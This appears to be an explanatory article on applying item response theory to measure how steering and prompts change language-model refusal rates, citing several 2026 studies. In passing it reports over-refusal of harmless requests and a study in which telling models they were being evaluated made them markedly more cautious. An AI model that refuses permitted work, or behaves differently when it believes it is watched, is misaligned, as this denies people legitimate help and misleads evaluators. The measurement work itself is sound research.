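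The rating question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the reading taken before the rating question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken after it.

In 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way. But only 9 of the 32 ratings were more closely related to their own probe than to the probes for the other three states. A rise in reported happiness after steering therefore shows that something changed, though it may not have been happiness. The probes may also measure the emotion expressed in the text instead of an inner state.

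Self-reports can be highly repeatable without being accurate. Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires in English and Chinese (*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, 2026). Repeated runs agreed well, but the profiles changed with the language. The models gave no valid answer to 13% of the items, with a range of 2% to 38% across models. An intervention could shift a model's average score just by changing which items the model answers.

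### One scale for different prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a refusal rate depends on the prompts. Item response theory separates the two influences by giving the model and each prompt a position on the same scale. Its two-parameter formula is

P = logistic(a · (θ − b))

Here P is the probability that the model refuses the prompt, and θ is the model's general tendency to refuse. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model would refuse it half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. A higher θ is not always better, even though psychologists call it an "ability", because a model can refuse too much.

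The table shows two made-up sets of harmful prompts and two values of θ.

| Prompt | a | b | Refusals at θ = 1 | Refusals at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 1 | −1 | 88% | 95% |
| Easy 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 95% |
| **Easy set** | | | **81%** | **95%** |
| Hard 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% | 27% |
| Hard 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 27% | 73% |
| **Hard set** | | | **19%** | **50%** |

A model with a θ of 1 refuses 81% of the easy set and 19% of the hard set. A researcher who knows a and b can recover the θ of 1 from either rate. Without those values, someone might compare this model's 81% on the easy set with the other model's 50% on the hard set and wrongly conclude that the first model refuses more readily. An intervention that raises θ from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to the refusal rate on the easy set and 31 on the hard set, although the change in θ is the same.

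### Anchor items and prompts that change

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that the theory leaves the origin and unit of the θ scale to convention. Adding 1 to θ and to every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling θ and every b while halving every a. Researchers often put the average test-taker at 0, so a θ of 1 among very cautious models may describe a different tendency from a θ of 1 among permissive ones.

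Anchor items connect such scales. They are prompts that appear in both studies with the same underlying difficulty and discrimination. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in study A, and 0, 2 and 4 in study B. Study B's values are then 2 more than twice study A's, so a θ of 3 in study B corresponds to 0.5 in study A. The anchors' refusal rates can differ between the studies, as long as models with the same θ, once converted to one scale, would refuse them equally often.

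Some prompts fail this condition. If two groups have the same θ but different chances of refusing a prompt, the prompt shows differential item functioning. One test estimates the prompt's a and b separately in each group and checks whether the estimates differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Another matches test-takers from each group by total score and compares how they answer the prompt. The groups can be people, languages or, for an intervention, the same model with and without steering.

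### Three applications to safety

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable items and up to 192 models. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so some prompts distinguished between models far better than others. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variation in θ between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%.

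Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. The correlations between θ on two harmful-request benchmarks and θ on a test of answering harmless requests were between −0.67 and −0.77. These opposing differences would partly cancel out in an average "safety score" over all eight benchmarks.

The researchers also used the θ scale to measure the effect of a system prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The system prompt raised θ by a median of 1.69. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1 that a model had refused half the time, a shift of that size would raise the refusal rate to 84%. The researchers didn't write graded versions of the instruction, so they measured only a single dose.

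Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used the same formula to shorten six benchmarks. Their procedure picks each new prompt based on the model's earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six selected prompts ranked held-out models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But random prompts did as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it took far fewer of them to reach a correlation of 0.90.

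Ranking very different models is easier than measuring a modest change in one model. Even if all six prompts had a discrimination of 2 and a 50% chance of refusal, the standard error of θ would be about 0.4. A developer comparing two steering coefficients would miss many changes in θ smaller than about 1. A developer can use the method to pick informative prompts for a dose-response curve, but will need many more than six.

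The third application, by Zhang and colleagues, used 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. They tested 61 configurations, built from 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, with this extended formula:

P(safe) = logistic(a · ((θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)))

The added terms are a model's own shift in a language (δ), the language's general difficulty (γ), and a prompt's extra difficulty in that language (τ). All three are zero in English. To distinguish these terms from one another, the researchers chose the 40 prompts whose parameters differed least between languages as anchors and held τ close to zero for them.

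English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family. Large values of τ also helped expose faulty prompts. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so answering it was not unsafe. However, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

The 40 anchors were better than the other candidate prompts but not perfect. In a separate test, they still behaved differently in 3 of 9 languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. In simulations, the selection method worked well when equal numbers of the affected prompts had become easier and harder. When half of all prompts had become harder by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors were affected ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

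### What carries over to interventions

Common scales, anchors and tests for differential item functioning carry over well to language models, because none of them requires the test-taker to be a person. They would let a developer compare refusal tendencies across test sets and find prompts that an intervention affects in an unusual way. The theory's other assumptions need checking each time. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) lists three for the two-parameter formula: the chance of a positive response rises with θ, a single trait determines that chance, and answers are independent once θ is known.

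Steering can easily break the first two. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering moved about a third of answers away from the target behavior. An increase in θ can't raise the probability of the behavior on some prompts and lower it on others, so those prompts would show differential item functioning between the steered and unsteered model. If many prompts did, a single θ would not describe the effect of steering.

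The evidence for a single safety trait is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that one factor dominated on their harmful prompts, but less clearly on a second dataset. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors, but in a broader collection that also tested truthfulness and needless refusal. A scale for refusing harmful requests is therefore easier to defend than a scale for "safety", but a developer would also need a second scale for refusing harmless requests.

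Prompts in a benchmark are unlikely to be independent when they are close variants of one request. If ten prompts were effectively identical, they would provide only as much information as one, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent would be about a third of its proper size.

The population of models that sets the scale is also unstable. Many of the models share training data or descend from the same base model, and companies keep replacing them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models in the study. In the multilingual study, the formula was better than simpler methods at predicting responses in a language left out of the fit. When a model family was left out instead, a simple table of average rates for each prompt and language predicted responses slightly better than the formula.

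Item response theory also cannot correct for a bad judge. If a judge consistently labels evasive answers as refusals, the fitted difficulties will reflect those wrong labels, and θ will measure evasion as well as refusal.

### Placing doses on a common scale

No published study appears to have placed a series of steering coefficients on such a scale. The closest is the multilingual study, which varied sampling settings instead, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, and gave each setting its own θ. Within the same model, θ differed by only 0.044 on average between settings. But top-p changed along with temperature, so these differences can't be attributed to temperature alone. They also can't be compared with the shift of 1.69 from the caution prompt, because no anchors link the two studies.

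A developer could measure steering this way as follows:

1. Choose one narrow behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, and collect prompts that range from easy to hard to refuse.
2. Estimate each prompt's a and b from many unsteered models, using one fixed judge.
3. Run the model to be steered at several coefficients, including zero, and treat each coefficient as a separate test-taker.
4. Test for prompts that respond differently under steering, and use the remaining ones as anchors.
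5. Estimate θ at each coefficient and plot it against the coefficient, with its uncertainty.
6. Use the curve to predict refusal rates on prompts left out of the fit, and check the predictions.

The fourth step is the hardest. If steering strongly affects half the prompts and barely affects the rest, we can't tell from the data which half is the stable reference. Reporting the results with each half as anchors would show how much they depend on that choice. The uncertainty in the fifth step matters because θ is an estimate, and Perrett and Kanopka show that treating such estimates as exact can bias later results. They recommend fitting the trait and the effect together.

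If the predictions in the last step hold, a developer could report that a coefficient of 2 raises θ by 1, and anyone with a calibrated set of prompts could work out the expected refusal rate. For a model that starts at a θ of 1, that rate would be 95% on the easy made-up set above and 50% on the hard one.
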